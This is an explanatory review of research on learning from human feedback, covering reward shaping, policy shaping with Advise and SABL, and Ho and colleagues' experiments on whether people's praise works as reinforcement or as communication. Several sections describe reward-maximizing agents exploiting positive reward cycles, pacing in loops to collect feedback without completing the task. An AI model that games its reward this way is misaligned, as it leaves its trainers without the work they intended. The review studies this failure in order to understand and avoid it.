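A positive reward cycle can exist even when the trainer scolds part of the loop. Suppose the dog's owner gives one treat for each step along the path towards the house, one treat for stepping out of the garden, and one scolding for each step onto a garden tile. In the three-by-three yard, the dog can walk up, up and right along the path, turn down through two garden tiles, and step left to where it started. Each lap brings four treats and two scoldings, a net gain of 2, whereas walking straight home earns four treats once. Ho and colleagues describe a dog that exploits its owner in much this way, doubling back through the flowers to earn the treats on the path again.

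A known method adds rewards without creating such loops. The designer gives every state a fixed score, and the extra reward for a move is the new state's score minus the old state's, adjusted for any discount. Without a discount, the extra rewards around any loop add up to zero. Griffith and colleagues point out that human feedback, which can be sparse and inconsistent, breaks this condition.

Advise avoids the problem because it never adds labels from different states together. The labels a dog receives on one tile affect only its choice on that tile. The dog gets a "wrong" each time it steps down into the garden from the top middle tile, next to the house. If it chooses only between stepping right to the house and stepping down, and C = 0.8, the feedback policy steps down with probability 0.2 after one lap, 0.06 after two and 0.015 after three. Each lap makes the next one less likely, however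 many treats the dog collects on other tiles.

In the same experiments, adding the labels to the reward led agents to repeat the same moves. In Frogger, Reward Shaping agents got stuck in endless loops whenever the reward for a "right" label was greater than 1, so the researchers had to keep it at 1. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between two neighbouring squares until the ghost came near and drove it away. In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) argue that policy shaping has generally done better than reward shaping because it avoids convergence problems by leaving the reward function unchanged.

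A dog that escapes the loop may still not get home. Ho and colleagues note that a trainer's labels may fit more than one policy. An owner who approves of any step that stays on the path will label both the step forward and the step back as "right". The dog then has no reason to prefer either, and without a task reward it will wander up and down the path, gaining nothing by it but not having learned to go to the house.

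### The label that never changes

Griffith and colleagues argue that, given enough time, the labels alone contain enough information for the agent to choose the optimal policy, provided that the trainer sometimes responds and C is not exactly 0.5. In the long run, the count drifts in one direction because correct labels outnumber errors when C is above 0.5 and are outnumbered when it is below. This argument requires each action in each state to have one true label that stays the same throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that policy shaping, like TAMER, assumes that feedback does not depend on the agent's policy, which their virtual-dog experiment contradicts.

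Advise does handle one way that trainers change. If a trainer gradually stops giving feedback as the agent improves, the counts stay where they are, so the agent keeps what it has learned. It cannot tell from the silence, however, that it is doing well. MacGlashan and colleagues say that policy shaping does not support tapering, which is too strong if tapering means only that the trainer responds less often.

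Successive approximation is a harder problem. Before the paper was published, a reviewer gave the example of psychologists who reward a rat for going near a chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. The reviewer asked how Advise would handle a trainer who is inconsistent in this systematic way.

Griffith and colleagues answered that the labels would guide exploration. Praise for going near the chain would lead the agent to spend more time there, while it learned from the environment's rewards which actions worked best. Once the trainer's feedback tapered off, the policy learned from those rewards should produce the right behaviour.

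The reply is reasonable for an agent that has a task reward, but it relies on that reward to correct outdated labels. The dog in the yard has no such reward. If its owner praises the detour at first and later scolds the dog for it, the dog has only a running total, in which the early praise counts as much as the latest scolding. A lower value of C cannot represent this owner either, because C describes random errors around a fixed right answer. The owner's early labels all favour the detour, and each was a sensible response to the dog's behaviour at the time.

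Later versions still assumed one correct answer. Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, replaced the label counts with a model pretrained on descriptions of Frogger moves. The model stayed fixed while the agent learned, so the agent might keep following poor advice. To limit this, they gradually reduced the model's influence as the agent gained experience. This fades all advice at the same rate, whether or not it is out of date, and the agent again needs a task reward to take over. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, trained a neural network to predict labels in tasks with too many states for a table of counts. Much like Advise, their network treats whether an action is optimal as a hidden fact that the trainer's yes-or-no feedback reveals imperfectly.

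## 2014 to 2016: inferring the trainer's strategy and what silence means

When a trainer doesn't respond to an action, Advise leaves its label counts unchanged. With some trainers this throws away useful information. For example, someone training a dog may give a treat for a correct response and nothing for a wrong one, so the missing treat is the only sign of a mistake. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) proposed two algorithms, SABL and I-SABL, that learn from silence as well as from praise and scolding. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) added more studies of how people train.

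An algorithm that treats feedback as reward has no obvious way to handle silence. *Learning Something from Nothing*, a companion paper by Loftin, Peng and colleagues, discusses what such an algorithm should do when the feedback is zero. Zero is better than −1, so perhaps the agent should carry on, but another action might have earned +1.

### When trainers respond

The model behind both algorithms describes the trainer in two stages. The trainer first judges whether the action matches the target policy, and makes a mistake with probability ε. The trainer then either responds or stays silent. After an action that the trainer judges correct, the probability of silence is μ+. After one that the trainer judges incorrect, it is μ−. Allowing for mistakes, the chances of silence are:

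- after a correct action, (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−
- after an incorrect action, εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

Loftin and colleagues named four trainer strategies according to whether the probability of silence is above or below one half after a correct action and after an incorrect one. They then classified training sessions by counting how often the trainer stayed silent after each kind of action.

| Strategy | After a correct action | After an incorrect action | Volunteers' sessions | Paid workers' sessions |
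|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | usually praises | usually scolds | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | usually praises | usually silent | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | usually silent | usually scolds | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | usually silent | usually silent | 3 | 10 |

The volunteers' figures count sessions, according to the journal paper, although the 2014 paper labels them as numbers of participants. The 227 sessions came from 105 people, some of whom trained several agents. The last column combines three studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and leaves out sessions in which the agent learned less than half of the task.

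Reward-focused training accounted for 55% of the volunteers' sessions but 11% of the paid workers'. Loftin and colleagues had recruited some of the volunteers from online dog-training communities, where teaching by reward alone is common. In the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to use this strategy. The paid workers also earned a bonus if their agent reached 90% accuracy, which may have encouraged them to respond to everything. Replacing the picture of a dog with a robot did not significantly change which strategies people used.

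Trainers made few mistakes when they responded. Loftin and colleagues estimated the error rate ε at 0.085 for the volunteers and 0.034 for the first paid study. These estimates cover only praise and scolding, because a mistaken judgment cannot be detected when the trainer stays silent.

### What one silence is worth

SABL, short for Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning, needs values for ε, μ+ and μ− in advance. It assumes that each situation has one correct action and starts by treating every action as equally likely to be correct. After each response, SABL multiplies each action's probability by the chance of that response if that action were correct, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The agent always takes the action most likely to be correct.

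When the trainer praises or scolds, the silence probabilities cancel out of this calculation, so SABL handles explicit signals exactly as Advise does when Advise assumes a single correct action, with C = 1 − ε. If μ+ = μ−, silence has no effect, so the algorithms differ only when a trainer is more likely to stay silent after one kind of action than the other.

Suppose the dog in the yard takes a step up from the starting tile and its owner says nothing. The dog has three possible steps there, so "up" starts with a probability of 1/3. The table uses ε = 0.05 and the silence probabilities that Loftin and colleagues chose for their simulated trainers.

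| Owner's strategy | μ+ | μ− | Chance of silence if "up" is correct | Chance of silence if "up" is wrong | Probability that "up" is correct after one silence | After two silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

For the punishment-focused owner, the first result is 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.14 + 0.14) = 0.75, with one term in the denominator for each possible step. Silence makes "up" more than twice as likely under this owner but nearly rules it out under the reward-focused one. Two silences from the punishment-focused owner would raise the probability of "up" more than one word of praise would, which would bring it to 0.90.

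Assuming the wrong strategy can lead the learner to the wrong behavior. If the dog assumes its owner is punishment-focused when the owner teaches with treats, it may trample the garden, receive no treat, and conclude that trampling is probably right. It then tramples again, and each further silence makes it more certain.

### Estimating the strategy while learning

Cederborg and colleagues tried to fix the meaning of silence by telling trainers how the agent would interpret it. I-SABL (Inferring SABL) instead lets trainers behave as they like and estimates μ+ and μ− from their responses.

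The estimate of the owner's strategy comes from situations where praise or scolding has already revealed the right action. Suppose the dog knows the right step on one tile, where its owner praised it once for taking that step and said nothing when it took a wrong one. If the three strategies in the table were equally likely beforehand, their probabilities become 0.88 for reward-focused, 0.10 for balanced and 0.02 for punishment-focused. When the dog then steps up from a different tile and the owner says nothing, the probability that "up" is correct falls from 0.33 to 0.09. It would have fallen to 0.08 if the dog had known for certain that the owner was reward-focused.

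The full algorithm allows μ+ and μ− to take any value between 0 and 1. It cannot check every possible policy, because their number grows exponentially with the number of situations. I-SABL instead uses expectation maximization, a standard method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and improving a best guess. It starts with a random policy and weighs every pair of silence probabilities by how well it would explain the trainer's responses if that policy were the target. It then chooses a new action for each situation, the one with the highest score:

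score(a) = α × (times praised − times scolded) + β × (times met with silence).

The weight α is positive if the trainer is right more often than wrong. The weight β is positive if the trainer's silences seem to follow correct actions and negative if they seem to follow mistakes. After every new action, the algorithm repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. For the reward-focused owner in the table, β/α would be −0.62, so each silence would count against an action about six-tenths as much as a scolding.

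### Volunteers train a cartoon dog

Both volunteer studies used the same online game. A cartoon dog stood in the middle of a field, and every two seconds a rat approached from one of 12 points around the edge. The dog ran up, down, left or right, and chased the rat away if that was the correct direction. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and ended the session when the dog had learned the task or seemed unable to. The dog's choice had no effect on where the next rat appeared, so the dog did not have to plan ahead.

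In the first study, 126 people took part and 71 finished training at least one dog. Loftin and colleagues compared SABL, set to assume a balanced trainer, with two algorithms that counted praise as +1 and punishment as −1 and chose the action with the highest average value. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as zero, as Cobot did. Dogs using SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for the algorithm that ignored silence and 19% for the one that counted it as zero. SABL also needed significantly fewer steps to get 75% and 100% of the task right.

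The version of SABL in this study assumed a balanced trainer and ignored silence, as the other algorithms did, so its lead did not come from interpreting silence. SABL treated explicit signals as evidence and used only the last signal after each action, so that trainers could correct a mistake, while the other algorithms added up every signal given for an action. The study does not show whether treating signals as evidence or using only the last one mattered more.

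The second study, the main test of learning from silence, compared I-SABL with the same balanced version of SABL. Of the 43 participants, 26 finished training at least one dog, and only four had no experience of training dogs. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. I-SABL also took significantly fewer steps to learn the whole task (p = 0.01), but the difference was not significant for learning 50% or 75% of it. Loftin and colleagues expected this pattern, since the algorithm must learn some correct actions from explicit signals before it can infer what silence means.

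SABL's own success rate fell from 53% in the first study to 23% in the second. Loftin and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger share of experienced dog trainers, who often said nothing after a mistake. This supports the idea that their silence carried information, but it also means that the second study tested I-SABL on the people it was most likely to help. It should help less with trainers like the paid workers, who were balanced in 86% of sessions. The p-values are also approximate, because the tests treated the sessions as independent even though some people trained more than one dog (51 in the first study and 18 in the second).

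### How many signals the agent needs

Loftin and colleagues used simulated trainers to test how a wrong assumption about the trainer's strategy affects learning. The agent moved around a 15-by-15 grid with 48 possible goals. It might also have to avoid either or both of two types of obstacle, which gave 192 possible target policies. Here the agent did have to plan, and it received only feedback. The table gives the average number of steps before the agent identified the right policy, with the number of explicit signals in brackets.

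| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 (39) | 47 (41) | 67 (60) | 66 (58) |
| Reward-focused | 69 (54) | 153 (71) | 65 (51) | failed in most runs |
| Punishment-focused | 76 (15) | 191 (37) | failed in most runs | 51 (11) |

I-SABL never did significantly worse than SABL with the correct assumption about the trainer's strategy. When the trainer was not balanced, I-SABL needed less than half as many steps as the version of SABL that assumed a balanced trainer. However, the simulated trainers followed the model exactly, and the algorithms knew the trainers' true error rate. The inference therefore worked when the model was right, but human trainers may not follow the model.

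With a punishment-focused trainer, I-SABL needed only 15 explicit signals. As the agent improved, it made fewer mistakes for the trainer to punish, and it took each silence as confirmation that its action was correct.

A trainer's feedback can taper even if their strategy never changes. With the table's probabilities for the dog, a punishment-focused trainer responds to 68% of actions when the agent is right one time in four, and to 14% when it is always right. A reward-focused trainer's response rate rises from 32% to 86% over the same range. A change in the amount of feedback therefore does not show that a trainer compares each action with the agent's current policy. Punishment-focused trainers were rare in these studies, though, so they are unlikely to explain most tapering. The rising feedback of a reward-focused trainer does fit Sophie's Kitchen, where trainers gave mostly praise and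 responded more often as the session went on.

### When the strategy changes during a session

Loftin and colleagues assume that a trainer's strategy stays the same throughout a session. To check this, they split each session in the first volunteer study at its midpoint and classified the halves separately. In 85% of sessions, both halves had the same strategy. Of the 64 sessions that began reward-focused, 10 ended balanced, often after the agent had improved. These figures probably understate how much trainers changed, because a trainer whose chance of staying silent after a correct action rose from 0.1 to 0.4 would remain in the same category.

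Some participants described such changes themselves. One rewarded every correct response at first, then only some as the dog improved, and ignored mistakes throughout. Another ignored mistakes at first because the dog was new to the task, then punished them once it had learned. In both cases, silence was at first a sign of a mistake and later became neutral or even a sign of approval.

An agent that misses this change can unlearn the right action. Suppose the dog has correctly learned that its owner is reward-focused, with the probabilities used above, and the owner then starts to praise only one correct step in three. Each praise multiplies the odds of the correct step against any alternative by 19, while each silence divides them by about 6. One praise and two silences roughly halve the odds, so the dog becomes less sure of the correct step as it keeps taking it. I-SABL would keep revising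 its estimate of the owner's strategy, but it would blend the owner's early and late habits because it fits a single pair of silence probabilities to the whole session. Loftin and colleagues suggest extending the model to handle changes of strategy.

Even with that extension, SABL would assume that the trainer judges actions only against the target policy. It therefore has the same difficulty as Advise with an owner who praises the detour at first and scolds it later. Six of the seven researchers who wrote the journal paper later worked on the 2017 COACH paper, in which MacGlashan and colleagues list SABL among the methods that wrongly assume feedback is independent of the agent's current policy.

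A later variant, Advantage-SABL, makes the probability of praise or scolding depend on the advantage of the agent's last action. *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks* (2019) uses it in a model where the trainer's feedback depends on action values known only to the trainer. Replacing "right or wrong" with an advantage allows for degrees of error, but the advantage must be measured against the agent's current policy for feedback to change as the agent learns.

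## 2015 to 2019: do people reward to reinforce or to communicate?

Cobot and the kitchen robot used feedback as reward, while Advise and SABL used it as a message about the right action. Each system's designers chose an interpretation and measured how well the agent learned. Ho and colleagues instead asked what kind of learner people's feedback suits. They reported their first two experiments at a conference in 2015 and the full series in 2019.

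### Two hypotheses, two learners

Their example is a two-year-old whose parents give him candy for using the toilet. If the candy is reinforcement, the parents expect him to use the toilet again because he wants more candy. If it is communication, they expect him to reason that using the toilet must be right, since it earned him candy. Theories of conditioning support the first view, which psychologists have long used to explain how parents teach children.

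Ho and colleagues built a model learner for each hypothesis. The models show what each kind of learner would do with the feedback and do not describe the people giving it.

The reward-maximizing learner treats feedback f as something to collect. It values an action by the feedback it gets now plus the discounted feedback it can get later if it behaves as profitably as possible:

Q(s, a) = f + γ × (the most feedback obtainable from the next state onwards).

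The action-signalling learner treats feedback as evidence about the target policy. Like SABL, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each policy the trainer might have in mind:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × the product of P(f | s, a, π*) over all the feedback so far.

Feedback runs from −1 (an electric shock) to +1 (a few treats). In the experiments, the chance of feedback f was proportional to 1 / (1 + e^(−2f)) after a correct action and to 1 / (1 + e^(2f)) after a wrong one. The ratio of the two is e^(2f), the factor by which feedback multiplies the odds that the action was correct. Praise (+0.5) multiplies the odds by 2.7, and treats by 7.4. If the dog has two possible steps from its starting tile, one word of praise raises the probability that its step was correct from 0.5 to 0.73. Doing nothing has f = 0 and leaves the odds unchanged. This is the label interpretation, except that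 stronger feedback counts as stronger evidence.

### How patient a dog must be to go in circles

The two learners behave differently when the trainer's feedback contains a positive reward cycle. Whether a reward maximizer exploits the cycle depends on its discount factor.

Suppose the trainer gives +1 for every right step and −1 for every wrong one, and the dog is on the path tile next to the house in the three-by-three yard. Going in earns 1 and ends the walk. The dog could instead step down into the garden (−1), left onto the path (+1), up (+1) and right (+1), which brings it back to the same tile, and then go in (+1). That plan is worth

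−1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴.

With γ = 0.9 the total is 2.1, so the loop is better than going into the house. With γ = 0.7 the total is 0.77, so going in is better. When γ is above about 0.74, the dog never enters the house, because it faces the same choice each time it returns to the tile. An action-signalling dog avoids the loop for the same reason Advise does.

Ho and colleagues prove the general result for a trainer whose feedback never changes. In the proof, they define a positive reward cycle as a loop that earns the learner more, after discounting, than the target policy does. If such a cycle exists, a learner that maximizes feedback will not settle on the target policy.

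A trainer who means to reinforce can remove the loop by giving treats only for reaching the house. Scolding harder also works, but in this example, with γ = 0.9, one scolding would have to outweigh about 2.1 treats. A trainer who means to communicate has no reason to do either. The experiments therefore checked whether people's feedback created loops, and then whether people tried to remove them.

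### Twenty-four dogs, one step each

In Experiment 1a, 39 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk helped train "a school of 24 distinct dogs" to take the path to the house. Each dog took a single step, and together the dogs covered every possible step from every tile. The workers gave feedback on a slider marked with a shock, a scolding, doing nothing, praise and treats. Because each dog was new, the researchers could map a person's feedback across the whole yard, unaffected by a dog's past behaviour.

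The six-step loop of up, up, right, down, down, left would have earned a dog +1.20 on average (95% interval 0.83 to 1.61). The workers also judged whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of punishment and reward to nothing. Of the 39 workers, 25 thought a dog would accept two scoldings in exchange for two praises, and 35 thought it would accept them for four praises. Combining these answers with the slider responses, Ho and colleagues counted 36 people who had produced at least one loop that they believed a dog would enjoy. A simulated reward maximizer with γ = 0.99 went in circles when given the feedback of 38 of the 39 workers.

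The researchers' claim that the workers produced a cycle "knowingly" is too strong. They knew that a dog would like the mixture, but no dog in this experiment could walk a loop, so nothing prompted the workers to notice that they had created one.

Ho and colleagues grouped people by the similarity of their feedback and found two main ways of teaching. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even one leading away from the house, and punished any step onto a garden tile. The researchers called this "state training". The other eight people fell into several small groups. The exact sizes depend on the method, since the researchers' 2015 conference paper used a different measure of similarity and put 17 people in each large group and five outside them.

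Neither hypothesis predicted state training, which works badly for both learners because a reward maximizer will pace along the path and an action-signalling learner cannot tell which direction is right. Misunderstanding the goal does not explain the pattern, because 11 of the 16 state trainers had mentioned the house when describing it. Ho and colleagues suggest that these trainers expected the dog to generalize from one path tile to all of them, or that they meant to teach "stay on the path" first and the full route afterwards. The experiment cannot test the second explanation, successive approximation, because each dog appears only once.

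Experiment 1b addressed the possibility that people had meant different things at different points on the slider, since a shock is a typical reinforcement and a scolding is a typical message. Eighty new workers used either a purely physical scale (shock, tap, nothing, rub, treats) or a purely verbal one (harsh scolding, scolding, nothing, praise, strong praise). Thirty-six of 40 people produced a loop with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the verbal one, and the two groups' numerical responses did not differ significantly. People apparently use physical and verbal feedback in much the same way, at least when both are pictures on a screen.

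### A dog that improves whatever the trainer does

A trainer who starts with generous treats could still be reinforcing if the treats stop once the dog knows the route. To test this, Experiment 2a gave 37 workers a single dog to train over eight "game days". The researchers had fixed its behaviour in advance. It moved at random or worse for two days, improved over the next three, and walked the path perfectly on days 6 and 7. On day 8 it walked the six-step loop. The workers believed they were teaching the dog, and all of them rated it as at least somewhat responsive to their feedback.

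On day 8, the loop would still have earned the dog an average of +0.67, although only 24 of the 37 workers gave the loop a positive total, according to the 2015 paper. Rewards for the three correct steps before the house fell by 0.034 a day but were still about 0.65 on the last day, above the slider's value for praise.

Experiment 2b allowed more time for the rewards to fade. Forty-one workers watched a dog that was perfect from day 5 to day 11 and walked the loop on day 12. Rewards for the correct steps fell faster, by 0.047 a day, to about 0.43 by day 12. The loop now earned +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero (95% interval −0.17 to 0.55).

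Ho and colleagues read both results as support for communication, because someone removing a loop on purpose could easily have made its total negative. The second result is weaker support because the loop had nearly vanished. Each day ended after six steps, so a dog that spent them all on the loop would never reach the house and would earn less than one that walked straight home. By the paper's own definition, the six-step loop was therefore a trap only for a learner that expected the day to continue. A shorter loop or a step back along the path could still have yielded a gain within six steps, but the researchers did not test every step on the final day as they had in Experiment 1.

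Once the dog was perfect, exact advantage feedback would have been zero for every correct step. People gave less and less feedback but were still praising the dog after seven perfect days. This was probably not because they had an outdated picture of the dog, since their daily ratings of its ability followed its true ability closely, with an average correlation of 0.95 in the first experiment and 0.93 in the second. Their ratings of its improvement followed the true changes less well (0.44 and 0.49). The 0.44 is a later figure and should be used instead of the 0.85 given in the 2015 paper. People can evidently judge how good a learner is, which policy-dependent feedback requires, but they still praise correct steps that are no longer an improvement.

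Fatigue could explain the decline in rewards. The best way to check is to see how trainers respond when a capable learner gets worse. In Experiment 2b, the dog got worse on day 13, choosing a wrong step 55% of the time, but Ho and colleagues report no result for the feedback on that day.

On day 12, the loop came to +0.19. If its three correct steps earned about 0.43 each, or 1.3 together, the other three must have totalled about −1.1. The same subtraction for day 8 of Experiment 2a gives about −1.3. The workers were therefore punishing trips into the garden almost as strongly after seven perfect days as others had after two. This rough calculation from published averages suggests that people had not simply stopped paying attention.

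### What people did when the dog exploited them

In Experiment 3, the dog actually learned from the feedback, so it could walk the loops that people's feedback created. Ho and colleagues randomly assigned 180 workers to six kinds of learner, two that treated feedback as signals and four that maximized it.

| Learner | How it uses feedback | What it assumes at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Action-signalling, uniform | Infers the target policy | All 2,592 possible policies are equally likely |
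| Action-signalling, state-reward | Infers the target policy | Only the 398 policies that would be best if each tile were worth −1, 0 or +1 |
| Model-free, neutral | Learns action values by trial and error | Every action is worth 0 |
| Model-free, optimistic | Learns action values by trial and error | Every action is worth 3.5 |
| Model-based, neutral | Knows the yard's layout and plans the most rewarding route | Every step earns 0 |
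| Model-based, optimistic | Knows the yard's layout and plans the most rewarding route | Every step earns 1 |

An optimistic learner tries every action because it expects untested ones to be good, while a neutral learner tends to stay with the first action that brings a reward.

Each dog trained for ten days, taking up to ten steps a day. In Experiment 3a, the dog followed its current policy 80% of the time and otherwise took a random different step. Even a dog that had learned the route perfectly would complete it without a slip only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so the researchers counted any day of fewer than seven steps as a success.

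Before the experiment, they used simulated trainers to check that the task was possible. One trainer punished steps into the garden and backward steps, and gave a large reward only for reaching the house. It eventually taught all six learners. Another trainer rewarded every correct step and did well mainly with the action-signalling learners.

The workers' results resembled those of the second simulated trainer. The workers taught all six kinds of learner to stay on the path, with no significant difference between them. When they tried to teach the dog to go into the house, the action-signalling dogs succeeded significantly more often than the reward-maximizing dogs (p < 0.001), which stayed on the path collecting treats. The gap grew from day to day.

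Among the dogs that maximized reward, the better optimizers learned less well from their teachers. Model-based dogs did worse than model-free ones, and optimistic dogs did worse than neutral ones. The neutral, model-free dog sometimes went home because it had not explored enough to discover that pacing earned more reward. A more capable reward maximizer would make the problem worse.

However, the kind of learner and the day of training together accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in success in Experiment 3a, by a standard approximate measure.

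The workers did not cut their rewards for the dogs that exploited them. They gave signal readers and reward maximizers almost the same average reward for correct steps toward the house (p = 0.86). Model-based dogs, which exploited the treats most effectively, received 0.05 more than model-free dogs on a scale where praise is 0.5.

Two variations, each with 180 new workers, gave similar results. In Experiment 3b the dogs never took random steps, so their pacing was easier to see. People again taught the action-signalling dogs more successfully, and they gave reward maximizers somewhat larger rewards for the steps closest to the house. In Experiment 3c the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom along a wooden floor without treading mud into a white carpet. The workers could praise or scold him, and they taught him much as others had taught the dogs.

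The experiment also provides an indirect test of tapering. If people reward a step less because the learner has mastered it, rewards should have fallen faster for the dogs that learned the route than for those that paced. Rewards fell over the ten days in all three versions, but the rate did not differ significantly between learners. The model-based dogs did receive slightly larger rewards, which is consistent with tapering, since a correct step has a greater advantage when the learner usually does something worse. Neither result is strong enough to settle the question, and the researchers had not designed the experiment to test for tapering.

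### Did people mean to communicate, or fail to reinforce?

The experiments show convincingly that untrained people's feedback misleads a learner that maximizes it, but it doesn't follow that people intended their feedback as communication. Someone trying to reinforce could create the same positive reward cycles by mistake, and Ho and colleagues observe that such cycles are a common error even among people who understand reinforcement learning. In Experiment 3, a worker who saw the dog pacing might have wanted to stop it without knowing how, since ten short days gave little time to work out that the praise was causing it.

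Some of the evidence favours the view that people intend to communicate. People who rewarded each correct step gave the action-signalling learner the feedback it needed and succeeded in teaching it. A person might also reward a pacing dog more because they think it has not understood the message. But state training, the most common pattern in Experiment 1a, sends an incomplete message, so people's natural way of teaching did not guarantee success with the label learner.

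Unlike real animals, the learners were driven only by feedback, with no penalty for walking. In Experiment 1a the six-step loop earned 1.20, or 0.20 a step. A dog that disliked each step two-fifths as much as it liked a "good dog" would gain nothing from the loop. A trainer who assumed that dogs tire, or want to go indoors, could therefore reward every correct step and still be treating feedback as an incentive. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they left such motives out. The objection applies less to Experiment 3, where people could see that their dog was not tiring of the game.

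Ho and colleagues also deliberately designed the yard so that a reasonable signalling strategy would produce a loop. The test depends on this, but it means that the experiments do not show how often loops arise in ordinary teaching. They leave for future research the question of whether parents create loops that children exploit. All the participants were online workers training cartoon learners for small payments. Experienced dog trainers might behave differently, since many of those in Loftin and colleagues' studies relied on reward alone. It is hard to guess how, because trainers who never punish leave nothing to offset the treats in a loop, but they may also know when to stop giving them.

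The two hypotheses do not cover every possibility. Ho and colleagues say that people may mix them, and that a reward can signal "correct" only because it is pleasant to begin with. Communication is also a broader idea than the label learner they tested, since a trainer who gives advantage feedback is communicating about progress. The experiments are evidence against the reward interpretation, but they don't show that labels are the right replacement.

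### Why a learner should treat praise as information

In *Social is special*, Ho and colleagues argue that learners do better to treat praise as information than as reward. Their main example is a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares in order to be praised, she has no reason to continue when he leaves the room. Similarly, if a Q-learning agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, and the action leads to nothing else of value, only 35% of the learned value remains after ten unpraised repetitions. If the daughter instead takes the praise to mean that sharing is worthwhile, she learns nothing new from its absence and can go on sharing.

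They call the second kind of learning "value feedback" because the teacher's response conveys what the teacher knows about an action's value. A learner can infer more from a value than from a reward. In their example, a toddler is scolded for climbing onto a chair next to a kitchen counter with a shiny knife on it. A reward maximizer learns that climbing on the chair leads to scolding. A child who asks what the scolding was for can work out that climbing onto the counter and playing with the knife are also bad ideas, without trying either.

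Richer inference helps only if the learner's assumptions suit the task. In Experiment 3a, people had more success with the uniform action-signalling learner than with the state-reward learner, which could generalize from one tile to others. The state-reward learner interpreted praise on the path to mean that path tiles were good in themselves, so people had to teach it that only the house mattered.

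Value feedback describes how good an action is if the learner chooses well afterward. This does not exactly match any of the three interpretations. Value feedback has degrees, unlike a label, and does not depend on what the learner usually does, unlike advantage.

The evidence for this account is indirect. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which children were still eating a disliked vegetable three months after they stopped getting stickers or praise for it, and kept sharing after adults stopped praising them for it. Much of the other evidence comes from research on imitation, and they describe it as circumstantial. They also argue that inferring what a teacher means takes mental abilities that other animals mostly lack, which would explain why animals so rarely teach by reward and punishment. One of the closest cases they found is the female cowbird, whose wing movements lead a male to repeat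 the songs she responds to. They acknowledge that such teaching may simply be hard to observe.

If people adjusted to the learner's mental abilities, they should teach dogs and children differently. The workers in Experiment 3 did not, but they were teaching cartoon dogs and children, so the result may not hold for real ones.

### Punishment that costs nothing

Punishment also lets researchers separate incentive from message, because a punishment can communicate without doing harm. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates. An earlier summary of the project, *Punishment*, describes three further experiments. People preferred the harmless punishment in some situations, looked for the message in a punishment, and expected the offender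 to learn more when the message was easier to infer.

These results do not depend on people failing to notice a loop, which was the main difficulty with the yard. Under an incentive theory, a harmless punishment should have little effect. But the experiments concern what people expect punishment to do, and they could be wrong. A harmless reprimand may also work as an incentive if the offender fears that something worse will follow.

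Later research has asked what people communicate when they punish. Mott and Solomon (2025), in *Undoing harm*, compared punishments meant to hurt the offender with punishments meant to undo the damage. People thought offenders who received the second kind were more likely to change for the better. When an offender mistook one kind for the other, people based their predictions on what the offender believed, not on what the punisher had done or intended. On this view, the learner's interpretation determines what feedback teaches.

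People also learn about a punisher from the punishment. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* proposes that people choose punishments partly by anticipating what observers will conclude about the punisher's values and motives. MIT's *Learning from punishment* describes experiments by Radkani in which people read about an authority punishing someone in an imaginary society. Their conclusions about the authority and about how wrong the act was depended on their prior beliefs. I-SABL makes a simple version of this inference when it uses a trainer's earlier responses to interpret silence.

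### When praise implies low ability

None of the learners in the yard considered what the trainer thought of them. Ho and colleagues cite older research, by Meyer and others, that shows why this matters. When people believed a teacher did not know their ability, they took praise as good news and criticism as bad news. When they believed the teacher did know, the pattern reversed, and praise could suggest the teacher expected little of them.

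The action-signalling model cannot reproduce this reversal because its feedback depends only on whether an action is correct. Ho and colleagues suggest adding the teacher's belief about the learner's competence, so that a teacher might criticize a correct action only if they consider the learner capable. Feedback would then depend on the learner's policy as the teacher sees it. The 2017 experiment tested this dependence by giving virtual dogs different histories before they took the same action.

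## 2017: the same action praised or scolded, depending on earlier behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues ran an experiment with virtual dogs on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare two hypotheses. The first, which TAMER, Advise and SABL all assume, is that feedback depends only on the quality of the action. The second is that feedback also depends on how often the agent would normally choose that action.

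### Three dogs that end up on the same detour

Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The dog could take the same three kinds of route as Fido in the yard. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green tiles, an "alright" dog moved left, then up and around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest path that avoided them. The researchers showed participants an example of each route and told them that earlier training had made their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task.

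After every step, participants responded on a slider, and the program recorded each response as a number from −50 to 50. The slider's labels included a mild electric shock and a scolding on the negative side, "Do Nothing" at zero, and praise and treats on the positive side. The slider returned to the middle for each new step, so participants had to choose a response again to repeat it.

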